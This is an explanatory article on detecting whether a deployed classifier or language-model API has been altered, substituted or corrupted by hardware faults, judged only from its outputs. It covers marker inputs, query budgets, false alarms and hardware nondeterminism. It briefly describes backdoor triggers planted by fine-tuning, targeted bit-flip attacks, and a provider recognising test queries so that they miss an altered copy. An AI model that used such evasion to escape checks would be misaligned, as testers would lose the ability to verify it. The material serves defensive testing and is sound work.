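# Detecting tampering with deployed AI models from their outputs alone

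## What does it mean to detect tampering from a model's outputs?

Tampering detection means finding out whether an AI model already in use has changed since someone last examined or approved it. The most direct way is to inspect the file that holds the model. Many people who rely on a model cannot do that, because it runs inside a sealed device or on another company's computers, behind an API (an interface through which programs send requests over a network). They see only the model's answers, but they can send inputs of their choice, called queries, and compare the answers with those of the unchanged model.

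The *provider* is whoever runs the deployed model and controls its answers, and the *tester* is whoever queries the model to find out whether it has changed. *Tampering* here means any change to the deployed model that the tester neither approved nor heard about, whatever the motive. The usual sense is narrower. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, limits tampering to intentional and unauthorized acts that modify a system, its intended behavior or its data. The wider sense fits this problem better because a tester who sees only the model's answers cannot see anyone's intentions.

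### Classifiers, weights and decision boundaries

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and the class it returns is called the label. For example, a classifier for handwritten digits takes a picture of 28 by 28 pixels and returns one of ten labels, "0" to "9". It calculates the label from the picture using weights, which are numbers set during training. One of the digit classifiers used in the experiments in *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) has about 670,000 weights.

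Two weights are enough to see how tampering shows in the labels. Take a spam filter that counts the links and the exclamation marks in a message and computes a score:

score = 2 × links + 1 × exclamation marks − 5

The label is "spam" if the score is above zero and "not spam" otherwise. Training sets the weights, 2 and 1, and the constant, −5. A message with three links and no exclamation marks scores 1, so it is labeled "spam". A message with two links and one exclamation mark scores zero and lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs for which two or more classes tie as the most probable.

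Suppose someone now lowers the weight on links from 2 to 1.6. The score of the message with three links falls to −0.2, so its label changes to "not spam". A message with ten links falls from 15 to 11 and is still "spam". One with a single link and a single exclamation mark goes from −2 to −2.4 and is still "not spam". The new weight moves the boundary, and only the inputs that the boundary passes over get a new label. Testers therefore look for markers, which are inputs chosen because their answers are likely to change if the model does. Le Merrer and Trédan devised algorithms to find them.

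A neural network does the same thing with more steps. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by its weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, and a last step turns the results into one probability per class (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018, *VerIDeep*). Some services return those probabilities. A tester with label-only access sees only the most probable class, which makes tampering harder to detect. Le Merrer and Trédan assume this kind of access.

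### Tokens, temperature and log-probabilities

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one: "tampering" might be "tamper" followed by "ing". At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which for Meta's Llama-3 has 128,256 entries, and then draws the next token at random according to probabilities that follow from the scores. If z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of that token is

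P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model can return only two tokens, "yes" with score 2 and "no" with score 1. At temperature 1 it returns "yes" 73% of the time and "no" 27%. At temperature 0.5 it returns "yes" 88% of the time, and close to temperature zero it returns "yes" almost every time. A log-probability is the logarithm of such a probability, by convention the one at temperature 1. Here it is about −0.31 for "yes" and −1.31 for "no". Log-probabilities carry more information than the tokens themselves, since a small change in the model may shift −0.31 to −0.33, which would be hard to notice from how often "yes" appears. Most services don't return them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports obtaining log-probabilities from 23% of the endpoints (each the address of one model at one provider) that could be reached through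 OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers.

Random sampling makes a language model's words vary, and the same study found that log-probabilities also fluctuate between identical requests to the same service. A server processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different chips. An unchanged model can therefore give different words and different log-probabilities from one minute to the next.

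### When two models are distinguishable

Le Merrer and Trédan define two different classifiers M and M′ as distinguishable from their answers if and only if M(x) ≠ M′(x) for some input x. Models with different weights can still give the same answer to every input. For example, doubling every number in the spam filter makes the score 4 × links + 2 × exclamation marks − 10, which changes the weights but not the label of any message. A tester who sees only the labels cannot detect it. The change may not matter, since users get the same labels as before for as long as the altered filter stays in place.

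To establish that two models are indistinguishable, a tester would have to try every input. This is infeasible even for small pictures, since there are about 10^236 possible 28 by 28 images with only black or white pixels. The practical definition therefore uses a finite set of inputs, and two models are indistinguishable on that set if they agree on every input in it. For example, the original spam filter and the version with the weight of 1.6 are indistinguishable on the set that holds the ten-link message and the message with one link and one exclamation mark, but adding the three-link message makes them distinguishable. Testing on a finite set can therefore prove that two models differ, but not that they agree on inputs outside the set.

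Le Merrer and Trédan also measure how much two models differ on a set of inputs by the share that get different labels, which is one third for the three messages above. The flip rate is the corresponding probability, the chance that an input of a given kind gets a different answer from the altered model. The number of queries a test needs depends on this rate. Le Merrer and Trédan call a model *stable* over a period if it remains indistinguishable from its initial version throughout. Detecting tampering then means finding one input that shows the model is not stable.

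The definition needs to change for language models. A single "no" in place of a "yes" doesn't show that the model has changed, because the unchanged model in the example says "no" 27% of the time. Two language models are instead distinguishable if, for some prompt, the probabilities of the possible replies differ. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) frames detection in practice as a statistical test. The tester picks a set of prompts, collects replies from the suspect service and from a reference, and checks whether the two samples could have come from the same distribution. The reference may be a trusted copy (a copy of the original model that the tester can run) or the same service at an earlier date. There are again far too many possible outcomes to cover (25 prompts with replies of 50 Llama-3 tokens allow more than 10^256 combinations), so these tests have to rely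 on a small sample of them.

### What can change

Most alterations change the model's weights. Fine-tuning does this by continuing the training on new data. For example, Le Merrer and Trédan retrained a digit classifier on 300 more images, which lowered its accuracy from 98.49% to 97.54%. Fine-tuning can also plant a trigger, also called a trojan or backdoor. He et al. describe a face-recognition model that identifies people correctly but returns the name "A. J. Buckley" for anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses. A tester cannot find some planted triggers with any practical number of queries.

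Other changes to the weights save money. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, typically 8 instead of 32. Pruning sets small weights to zero to make the model smaller. These changes can have a tiny effect on accuracy. Quantization moved the accuracy of that same digit classifier from 98.49% to 98.51%. A hardware fault or a deliberate attack can flip a single bit in memory, which can change an individual weight more than either method does. In a common 8-bit format, a weight of 3 becomes −125 when its highest bit flips.

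The provider may also leave the model intact and serve another one under its name. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this substitution. They include smaller models from the same family, quantized or fine-tuned versions of the original, and models from other families. A customer who pays for Llama-3.1-405B might get the 70B version on some or all requests. The obvious motive is to save money, though a provider might also reroute requests because the right model is overloaded.

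Lastly, a model's answers can change while its weights stay the same. Many services put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's message, and changing that prompt can change the answers. The software that runs the model can also change them. In August 2025, a faulty server configuration at Anthropic occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in a reply to an English question, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

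### Changed, unauthorized, harmful

Whether a change is authorized does not determine whether it does harm. On May 14, 2025, someone altered the system prompt of the Grok bot on X so that it gave a specific response on a political topic. xAI, the company behind Grok, called this an "unauthorized modification" in a statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. In April 2026 Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to make its models less wordy. This authorized change, in combination with other prompt changes, hurt the quality of the models' code, and the company withdrew it four days later. Nobody deliberately introduced the faults of August 2025, but one of them, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. If a host quantized the digit classifier without permission,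 the change would be unauthorized but would not reduce accuracy.

A query test directly addresses only whether the model changed. It can't determine whether the change was authorized, which depends on who had the right to make it. Whether the change was harmful depends on whether the new answers are worse at some task, which takes a separate measurement. A difference in answers also doesn't identify its cause. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that their log-probability method does not distinguish a new model from new server software. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers also shift their outputs through undocumented sampling settings and default system prompts, so a mismatch with the reference is not by itself evidence of substitution. The size of the difference is a poor guide too, since some of the commercial Llama services that Gao and colleagues measured were further from Meta's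 published weights than an entirely different language model would have been.

### Who checks whom

How much a detected change tells the tester depends on what else the tester knows. Two situations cover most of the research.

In the *owner's check*, an honest owner tests a device or host that may have altered the model. For example, the owner might be a company that has shipped a classifier inside its products or uploaded one to a cloud service. It has kept a trusted copy, so it can work out the right answer to any input and search for good markers in advance. It also knows which updates it approved, so any other change a test finds is unauthorized, however it came about. He et al. use the same test for an intruder who swaps the model on its way to the cloud, one who breaks into the storage, and a dishonest host that compresses the model to save money. Le Merrer and Trédan have this situation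 in mind when they define an attack as any action on the weights by someone other than the model's creator or operator.

In the *user's check*, a user tests the company that both owns the model and runs the service. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe this tester as an "unprivileged user", who can choose a prompt and a temperature and collect the reply. Often the user can only compare replies with reference answers recorded earlier from the same service, which can reveal a change since the recording but not a substitution made before it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes checking whether the service is the one that somebody evaluated last time from checking whether it is the model it is advertised as. Where a company has published the weights, a user with enough hardware can also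 check the latter by running a trusted copy for comparison.

Even then, the user does not know what the company approved, so they cannot tell an unannounced update from sabotage. Asking the company may not help. The log-probability study followed 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The researchers wrote to some of the providers about the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

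### False alarms and power

Because language models sample their answers randomly, a test can flag an unchanged model or miss a changed one. The test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags an unchanged model, and its power is the probability that it flags a changed one.

Suppose a model answers a certain prompt with "yes" 80% of the time, and some change lowers this to 50%. The tester sends the prompt ten times and raises an alarm if "yes" comes back five times or fewer. An unchanged model will trigger the alarm by chance in 3.3% of tests, which is the false-alarm rate. The changed model will trigger it in 62% of tests, which is the power, so the tester misses the change 38% of the time. Raising an alarm at six or fewer increases the power to 83%, but the false-alarm rate rises to 12%. The tester can improve one without worsening the other by sending more queries. With twenty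 queries and an alarm at twelve or fewer, the false-alarm rate is 3.2% and the power is 87%.

Researchers usually fix the false-alarm rate, then report the resulting power. Gao and colleagues set theirs at 5%. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, their best test had a median power of 77.4% against models that were quantized or carried a watermark (a statistical pattern that makes generated text recognizable later). Power depends on the change being detected, and the test's power was much lower against the mildest quantization, from 32 bits to 16.

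Detection looks simpler for classifiers. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that false alarms cannot happen if the original always returns the same label for the same input, because the owner recorded the labels before release and any new label means the model has changed. This condition may not hold across different chips, though, since markers tend to lie close to a decision boundary, where a small difference in arithmetic might be enough to change a label.

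False alarms accumulate when a test is repeated. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a tester who checks an unchanged service every day should expect a false alarm about every twenty days, and across hundreds of services false alarms would far outnumber real detections. Chauvin and colleagues queried their endpoints hourly, so they reported a change only when the difference in log-probabilities was both large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. Such a strict rule limits false alarms but misses small changes.

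## Why test a deployed model by querying it?

A tester who can read a model's file has a better test than querying the model. They can compute the file's hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and compare it with the approved version's hash. This catches any change to the file, including one that leaves all the model's labels the same. But as Le Merrer and Trédan point out, it requires direct access to the model, which many testers lack. Attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of what it has loaded, works remotely, but only if both sides have set up the system it needs.

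A tester can query a model through the interface it already has, so the provider doesn't need to install special hardware or reveal the weights. For example, a device that classifies road signs already accepts pictures and returns labels, and a chat service already accepts prompts. Queries can also reveal changes to a chat service's system prompt or server software, which aren't in the model file. However, a query tests only the parts of the system that affect its answer.

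### How models on devices change

Device makers often alter a model to fit it onto a small chip. Quantizing 32-bit weights to 8 bits shrinks the model to a quarter of its size, and quantizing them to 4 bits shrinks it to an eighth. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, measured the loss of accuracy on 4,096 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, fell from 75.6% to 75.2% with 8-bit weights and to 74.7% with 4-bit weights.

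Someone can also replace the weights while the model is in transit to the user or after it arrives. *Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks* (Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues, 2021) considers intruders with different degrees of control over a device such as the computer in a self-driving car. An intruder with full privileges can rewrite any weight, while one attacking a well-protected system may only be able to flip bits at roughly random places in memory.

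Bits can also flip without an attacker. *AFarePart* (2025) attributes such faults to voltage noise, timing errors and radiation. Low-power devices are especially prone to them because they have less error-correcting circuitry and run at lower voltages. The most frequent faults affect the least significant bits of a weight, where each does little harm, but the harm accumulates. More protective hardware would help, though *BARE-AI* (2026) notes that it uses more power and chip area, reduces speed, and fails against flips that an attacker has chosen.

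### How much accuracy bit flips cost

Breier and colleagues measured the damage from memory faults in four classifiers. Each time, they wrote a 4-megabyte segment of a network's weights to a memory chip, disturbed the chip with one electromagnetic pulse, read the contents back and tested the network with the corrupted segment in place. The pulse changed 6% to 7.5% of the bits on average, depending on the number format. The table gives the accuracy of one network, VGG-11, before and after faults in different parts of it. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

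| Weight format | Before | Fault near the start | Fault in the middle | Fault near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 68.31% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| 16-bit floating point | 68.34% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| 8-bit integer | 68.19% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| 4-bit integer | 68.16% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |

The formats differ so much because of how they store numbers. A 32-bit floating-point weight consists of a sign s, an exponent e and a fraction m, and its value is

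(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

The weight 0.5 is stored with an exponent of 126. Flipping the exponent's highest bit raises it to 254, which turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. One weight that large can swamp everything else the network calculates. An 8-bit integer weight always stays between −128 and 127, which limits the damage.

The more damage a fault does, the easier it is to detect. When the 32-bit network collapses, almost any photograph it used to classify correctly gets a new label. But the fault in the middle of the 8-bit network reduced the number of correct answers by only two in 4,096, even though it changed roughly two million bits, so ordinary photographs would probably not reveal it.

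An attacker who chooses which bits to flip needs to flip far fewer of them. Breier and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which about 13 flips reduced a classifier's accuracy to nearly zero. *BARE-AI* reports that fewer than ten flips can ruin Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion weights.

### Faults that a hash of the file misses

To run a model, a device copies it from storage into working memory. A fault in the working copy changes the model's answers but leaves the stored file intact, so the file's hash still matches.

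In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) produced such faults in a commercial USB stick that runs image classifiers. They loaded one of three networks, applied a single electromagnetic pulse and had the device classify 512 ImageNet photographs. At a sensitive spot on the chip, 18% to 31% of pulses reduced accuracy from 71–78% to below 5%. The device kept returning answers as usual, but it continued to misclassify photographs until the researchers reloaded the model, which restored the original accuracy every time.

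The same thing happened when the pulse came while the device sat idle with the model loaded, before it had started on the pictures. A check at loading time would therefore have passed. The device's software offers no way to read the weights back, so the working copy could not be hashed. A hash might not have been enough anyway, because it would reveal only corruption of the weights, and the researchers could not tell whether the pulse had corrupted the weights, the program that processes them or the chip's settings.

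A query can reveal any of these faults that changes the model's answer. Kučerák and colleagues recommend classifying a fixed reference picture at regular intervals and comparing the label with a stored one. They recorded 22 collapses of ResNet-50. In 12, the network gave every picture the same label, which two reference pictures with different correct labels would always expose. In the other 10, about 23% of pictures kept their original label, so a single reference picture would miss the fault about a quarter of the time. Milder faults are much harder to catch this way, since some changed the labels of only one or two pictures out of 512.

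The experiment shows that such faults can occur, but not how often they do in normal use. It used one device, and the researchers had searched for a spot where pulses had a large effect. When they applied pulses to the idle device at 2,750 random positions, only three clearly caused a collapse.

### Functional tests for neural-network chips

Functional testing checks a chip by its outputs on chosen inputs. *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2019) adapts it for companies that buy a finished neural network and cannot look inside. The vendor chooses some test inputs, encrypts them together with the correct outputs and ships them with the network. The buyer runs the inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs. Any difference means the network has changed since it left the vendor.

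Luo and colleagues chose the inputs by how many weights they test. An input *activates* a weight if a slight change to the weight would change the network's output. In the spam filter described earlier, a message without links does not activate the weight on links, because the filter multiplies that weight by zero. The coverage of a set of inputs is the share of all weights that at least one of them activates:

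coverage = number of weights activated by at least one input / total number of weights

On average, a training picture activated 46% of the weights in a digit classifier and 36% in a classifier of small color photographs. Pictures of random noise activated only 13% and 12%. The method therefore starts with training pictures, and at each step adds the one that activates the most weights not yet covered. Once new training pictures add little coverage, it generates artificial ones by adjusting the pixels until the part of the network made up of the uncovered weights classifies the picture correctly.

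High coverage doesn't guarantee detection, especially when the tester sees only labels. A message with three links activates the weight on links, but lowering that weight from 2 to 1.8 only reduces the message's score from 1 to 0.4, so the label is still "spam". A tester who sees the score would notice the change. Köylü and colleagues use this in a detector that periodically runs one reference picture and compares the probabilities of all 1,000 classes with stored values. It typically caught more than 96% of faults. If any value differs, the device can reload the network, or a car can warn the driver that it is about to switch off automated driving.

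*AID* (2021) describes a method that needs only the label the model outputs. With at most four specially generated inputs, it detected eight kinds of change, including backdoors and compression, without false alarms.

Later work mostly tests for faulty hardware and uses even fewer inputs. In *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, Ahmed and Tahoori (2023) use a single input to test chips that store weights as electrical resistances and calculate inside the memory. They report up to 24% better fault coverage than existing methods, with 10,000 times fewer inputs. *Few-Shot Testing* (2024) also tests this type of chip with one input.

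*Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) applies the idea to the circuits that multiply inputs by weights. Each time the chip loads a new block of weights, it runs four test inputs in four clock cycles. Correct results make it very likely that the chip will calculate correctly with that block, though they do not prove that every circuit works. An outside tester can't run this check because the test inputs go directly to the circuits instead of through the model's normal interface.

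### Practical obstacles on devices

A test picture may take a different route through the device than a real one does. Köylü and colleagues assume that a self-driving car's camera sends its pictures to the network through a separate buffer, because the car has to react quickly. A test picture loaded from memory would not reveal a fault in the camera or that buffer. Holding a printed picture up to the camera would test both, but the lighting and angle would vary, which could change the label the network gives to a marker close to a decision boundary.

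Devices also process pictures before classifying them, for example by shrinking them to the network's input size. This can remove the small pixel differences that make a marker sensitive. The owner can avoid this by processing each candidate the same way before choosing the markers and recording the reference answers.

If the owner records reference answers from a 32-bit copy of a network but ships the 4-bit version, the difference in precision can cause false alarms. Breier and colleagues found that this compression lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 68.8% to 67.2%, so at least 62 of the 4,096 photographs got a different label. Querying an untouched device with any of those photographs would trigger an alarm. It is safer to record the answers from the 4-bit version, running on a device of the same type that the owner knows to be sound.

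If a device is offline, the owner can't query it remotely, so it has to test itself with stored inputs and answers. The software that uses the classifier can run the check at fixed intervals, which limits how long a detectable fault goes unnoticed. This works well against accidental faults. An intruder who controls the device is harder to catch because they could replace the stored answers or make the check always pass. Luo and colleagues use encryption to protect the answers, and Köylü and colleagues suggest tamper-proof memory, but neither method protects the software that compares the answers with the model's outputs.

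### What an API returns

Over an API, the tester can usually send any input but cannot control how much information comes back. Security researchers have advised image classification services to withhold class probabilities because the probabilities help outsiders copy a model. Testers then need more queries. He et al. detected known attacks with fewer than three test inputs when they could see probabilities or a ranking of several labels, and with fewer than ten when they could see only the top label.

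For language models, Cai and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that 11 providers returned in March 2025:

| Log-probabilities returned for each position in the text | Providers |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens | DeepSeek, OpenAI |
| Up to 5 tokens | Anyscale, Hugging Face, Vertex AI |
| One token | Cohere, Together.ai |
| None | Anthropic, AWS Bedrock, Mistral, Nebius AI |

Seven providers gave full control over temperature and similar settings, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek gave only partial control. Testers need that control to send every query at the same temperature.

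Providers have also withdrawn features that testers could have used. Many APIs once let users raise or lower the score of any token, so that the model would use it more or less often. In 2024, researchers showed that this setting could reveal the model's scores for its entire vocabulary, and several major providers then removed or restricted it. These providers had a legitimate reason to protect their models, but Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could limit its outputs in the same way to avoid detection.

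### Silent changes to commercial services

Commercial services have changed without their users' knowledge. This happened three times in 2025 to the Grok bot on X, including a change to its system prompt in May. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the incidents to rogue employees or bad updates. A hash of Grok's weights would not have revealed the change to its system prompt, but querying the bot could have, if the new instructions affected its answers to the questions asked.

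The server faults at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks, even though the routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at its peak. A single test query sent in the worst hour would have had an 84% chance of reaching a working server. Ten queries would have had about an 83% chance of reaching a faulty server at least once, if the service routed each query independently. The tester would still have had to distinguish the faulty reply from normal variation.

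In April 2026, Anthropic instructed its models to be less wordy, and their code became worse. Comparing the length of replies before and after the change might have quickly revealed the instruction, but it would not have shown that the code was worse.

### Promises about fixed versions

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer dated versions of their models, so that customers can stay with one version after a newer one comes out. This protects them from announced upgrades, but not from faults in the server software like those of 2025.

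Customers also have no direct way to check that the provider has kept the weights fixed. The provider's server fills in the version name sent with each reply, and it could return the same name for a different model. Chauvin and colleagues conclude that users have no guarantee that the model behind an API stays the same. Customers can still record reference answers when they adopt a version, then repeat the same queries later and compare the answers.

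## How many queries expose a changed classifier?

The number of markers an owner must send to check a classifier depends mostly on the flip rate, which is the share of markers that the altered model labels differently. If the flip rate is 50%, seven queries will almost certainly expose the change, but at 1% the owner needs several hundred.

### The query budget

Suppose each marker flips with probability p, independently of the others. One query then misses the change with probability 1 − p, and s queries all miss it with probability (1 − p)^s. The probability that at least one of them reveals the change is therefore

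P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p)^s

Le Merrer and Trédan use this formula to work out how many queries a test needs. Solving it for s gives the smallest number that detects the change with probability c:

s = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), rounded up to a whole number

For 99% detection at a flip rate of 0.5, the formula gives 6.64, so the tester needs seven queries. Le Merrer and Trédan round down to six, which detects the change only 98.4% of the time. They also round down at a flip rate of 0.01, to 458 queries, but there the shortfall is negligible.

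| Flip rate | Queries for 95% detection | For 99% | For 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 20% | 14 | 21 | 31 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

At a low flip rate p, a 99% chance of detection takes about 4.6 / p queries, so halving the flip rate doubles the number of queries. Raising that chance to 99.9% takes only about 50% more queries.

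A tester who sends the markers one at a time can stop at the first changed label. On average this takes 1/p queries, where p is the flip rate, so it takes two queries at a flip rate of 50% and 100 at 1%. If the model hasn't changed, the tester has to use the whole query budget every time.

The same arithmetic applies to stored files. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes how a customer can check that a storage company still has a file by asking about randomly chosen blocks. If the company has lost 1% of the blocks, asking about 460 random blocks reveals the loss with more than 99% probability. Here p is the share of missing blocks, but for a classifier p depends on the change and the markers, so the owner has to estimate it by experiment.

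### When only some requests reach the altered model

Suppose a service runs ten copies of a classifier, someone alters one of them, and the service sends each query to a random copy. If the altered copy would label a marker differently half the time, each query with that marker reveals the change with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Detecting the change with 99% probability then takes 90 queries, compared with 7 if every query reached the altered copy.

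The tester should send 90 different markers instead of repeating a few. Sending one marker 90 times would almost certainly reach the altered copy, but there is a 50% chance that the marker is one that doesn't flip, in which case all 90 queries would miss the change. Sending ten markers nine times each would detect the change 97.4% of the time.

This calculation assumes the provider routes queries at random. A provider that can recognize test queries could keep them all away from the altered copy, and then no number of them would expose the change.

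### Why correlated markers weaken the formula

Le Merrer and Trédan explicitly assume independence. The assumption holds if the owner draws the markers at random from a large pool and p is the share of that pool that this alteration flips. The owner rarely knows that share, because they don't know what the alteration will be. They are more likely to have an average flip rate over several alterations, and using it in the formula makes the test look better than it is.

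For example, suppose two alterations are equally likely, one that flips 90% of the markers and one that flips 10%. The average flip rate is 50%, so the formula gives a 99% detection rate for seven queries. Seven queries catch the first alteration almost every time but miss the second with probability 0.9^7, or 48%, so the overall detection rate is 76%.

Markers can also be too similar to each other. If an owner makes 90 markers by slightly varying nine pictures, the ten versions of each picture will tend to flip together or not at all. In the extreme case, the 90 markers work no better than nine, and at a flip rate of 5% they would detect the change 37% of the time instead of 99%. An owner can reduce this problem by starting from many different pictures and covering every class, since a change might move the boundary between "3" and "8" but barely move the one between "1" and "7".

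### Why a deterministic classifier gives no false alarms

The budget formula assumes that a single changed label proves that the classifier has changed. This is safe as long as an unchanged classifier always repeats the labels the owner recorded. The owner can then send more markers or repeat the test every hour without accumulating false alarms. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, which describes another way to make markers, also claims "guaranteed zero false-positives".

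That condition has to hold on whatever hardware the test uses. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) call a model's output deterministic if it never varies on one platform, and consistent if it is also the same on every platform.

Rounding can break both properties. Schlögl and colleagues illustrate this with a computer that keeps only one significant digit. It rounds 11 to 10, so it calculates (7 + 4) − 5 as 5 but 7 + (4 − 5) as 6. Real chips keep many more digits, but they add up millions of products, and different chips add them in different orders.

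Schlögl and colleagues ran image classifiers on 75 combinations of processor, number of cores and memory, and got up to 26 different sets of class probabilities for the same model and picture. Results never varied from run to run on CPUs, but 39 of 99 did on GPUs. The software they used tries several methods of calculation just before the first picture and picks the fastest, so the choice can depend on how busy the machine is. One GPU produced four different results in 33 runs. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports a similar case on AMD hardware, where a single operation gave three different outputs over 10,000 runs with the same input.

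These differences are usually far too small to change a label, and Schlögl and colleagues found that label changes were rare for ordinary pictures. But a marker may lie right next to a decision boundary. Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *iNNformant*, deliberately made inputs whose label reveals which hardware is running the model. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) does the same by adjusting an image until one model classifies it differently on two platforms. An owner who records the reference answers on one chip and tests the model on another could therefore accidentally create a marker whose label depends on the hardware.

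### How often sound devices disagree

Quantized models are more prone to this problem, even with ordinary pictures. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran the same 8-bit ResNet-50 file on several chips and compared their labels for 1,000 photographs. Two chips that used the same kernel, the low-level routine that multiplies and rounds the numbers, agreed on all 1,000. Chips with different kernels disagreed on 35 to 42. With 32-bit weights, every pair that Shin compared agreed on every photograph.

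At a disagreement rate of about 4%, a seven-query test would raise a false alarm about a quarter of the time if the owner recorded the reference answers on one of these chips and tested an untouched device with a different kernel. The owner could not detect this problem from accuracy figures, because the disagreements left accuracy almost unchanged. Shin tested only one unit of each device, so the rates may differ on other units.

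Predictions may also change for reasons outside the model. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) tested five phones on the same photographs. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones agreed with each other, but their predictions differed from those of the Samsung, Pixel and Sony phones. The differences disappeared with PNG files instead of JPEGs, so the researchers suspected that the phones' operating systems decode JPEGs differently. A tester can avoid this problem by storing the markers as PNG files.

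Differences between chips are harder to avoid. The owner can record the reference answers on a device of the same type, and can also run every candidate marker on several untampered devices and discard any marker that gets more than one label. This removes some of the inputs closest to a decision boundary, which may be the most sensitive to tampering.

If some disagreement remains, a single changed label no longer proves tampering, so the owner has to set a threshold. Suppose markers flip 4% of the time on a sound device and 50% of the time on an altered one. With 20 markers and an alarm at four or more changed labels, the false-alarm rate is 0.7% and the power is 99.9%. The test needs far more queries if the alteration flips few markers. Distinguishing a flip rate of 5% from a background rate of 4% takes roughly 7,000 queries for a power of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. With no background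 flips, 90 queries would be enough to detect a 5% flip rate with the same power.

### Four ways to choose the inputs

A classifier gives each class a score, and the margin of an input is the gap between its two highest scores. Changing the weights flips the label only if it closes that gap, so a good marker is an input with a small margin. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes the same observation about medical image models, where small numerical differences are harmless when the margin is large but become visible when they change the leading class. Le Merrer and Trédan compare four ways of choosing inputs, which require different amounts of knowledge about the model.

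| Input | What the owner needs to make it |
|---|---|
| Random test image | A collection of typical pictures |
| Random black-and-white image | The size of the model's input |
| Image sensitive to weight noise | The model's weights and candidate images |
| Image just across a boundary | The model's weights and starting images |

In every case the owner also needs the original model's labels for the chosen inputs.

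*Random test images.* The owner draws pictures from the test set, the collection that the model's developers use to measure its accuracy, and records the original model's labels. This takes no effort, but it works poorly for an accurate classifier. If the original and the altered model both label a picture correctly, they give it the same label. They can disagree only on pictures that at least one of them gets wrong, so

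flip rate ≤ error rate of the original + error rate of the altered model

Fine-tuning raised the error rate of Le Merrer and Trédan's digit classifier from 1.51% to 2.46%. The predicted label must therefore have changed for at least 0.95% of the test images, the difference between the two rates, and at most 3.97%, their sum. Detecting the change 99% of the time with random test images would thus take between 114 and 483 queries. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* calls ordinary images a costly way to test a service that charges for each query.

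*Random black-and-white images.* The owner makes each of the image's pixels (784 for a digit classifier) black or white at random. The result looks like static, but the classifier still labels it as one of the ten digits. The owner doesn't need real pictures or access to the weights. Changes to the weights can flip these labels, possibly because training teaches the classifier to separate pictures of digits but doesn't push its boundaries away from static.

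To find images sensitive to small weight changes, the owner adds a little random noise to the weights of a trusted copy of the model, then runs candidate images through both the original and the noisy version. Any image that the two versions label differently becomes a marker. The noise stands in for a change that the owner can't predict.

Suppose the noise changes the earlier spam filter's weights from 2 to 2.1 for links and from 1 to 0.95 for exclamation marks. A message with two links and one exclamation mark now scores 0.15 instead of 0, so its label changes to "spam" and the owner keeps it as a marker. A message with ten links scores 16 instead of 15 and is still "spam", so the owner discards it.

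*Images just across a boundary.* The owner adjusts the pixels of an ordinary image in small steps and stops when the model gives it another label, so the image lies just beyond the decision boundary. The owner chooses which way to adjust each pixel by calculating from the weights how it affects the scores. Attackers use the same technique to make adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them.

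*Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a small shift of the boundary can change the label of an input next to it. But the label changes only if the boundary moves across the input. The message with two links and one exclamation mark flips if someone raises the weight on links slightly. If someone lowers that weight to 1.6, the message's score falls from 0 to −0.8 and its label stays "not spam". The message with three links reveals that change because it lies on the other side of the boundary.

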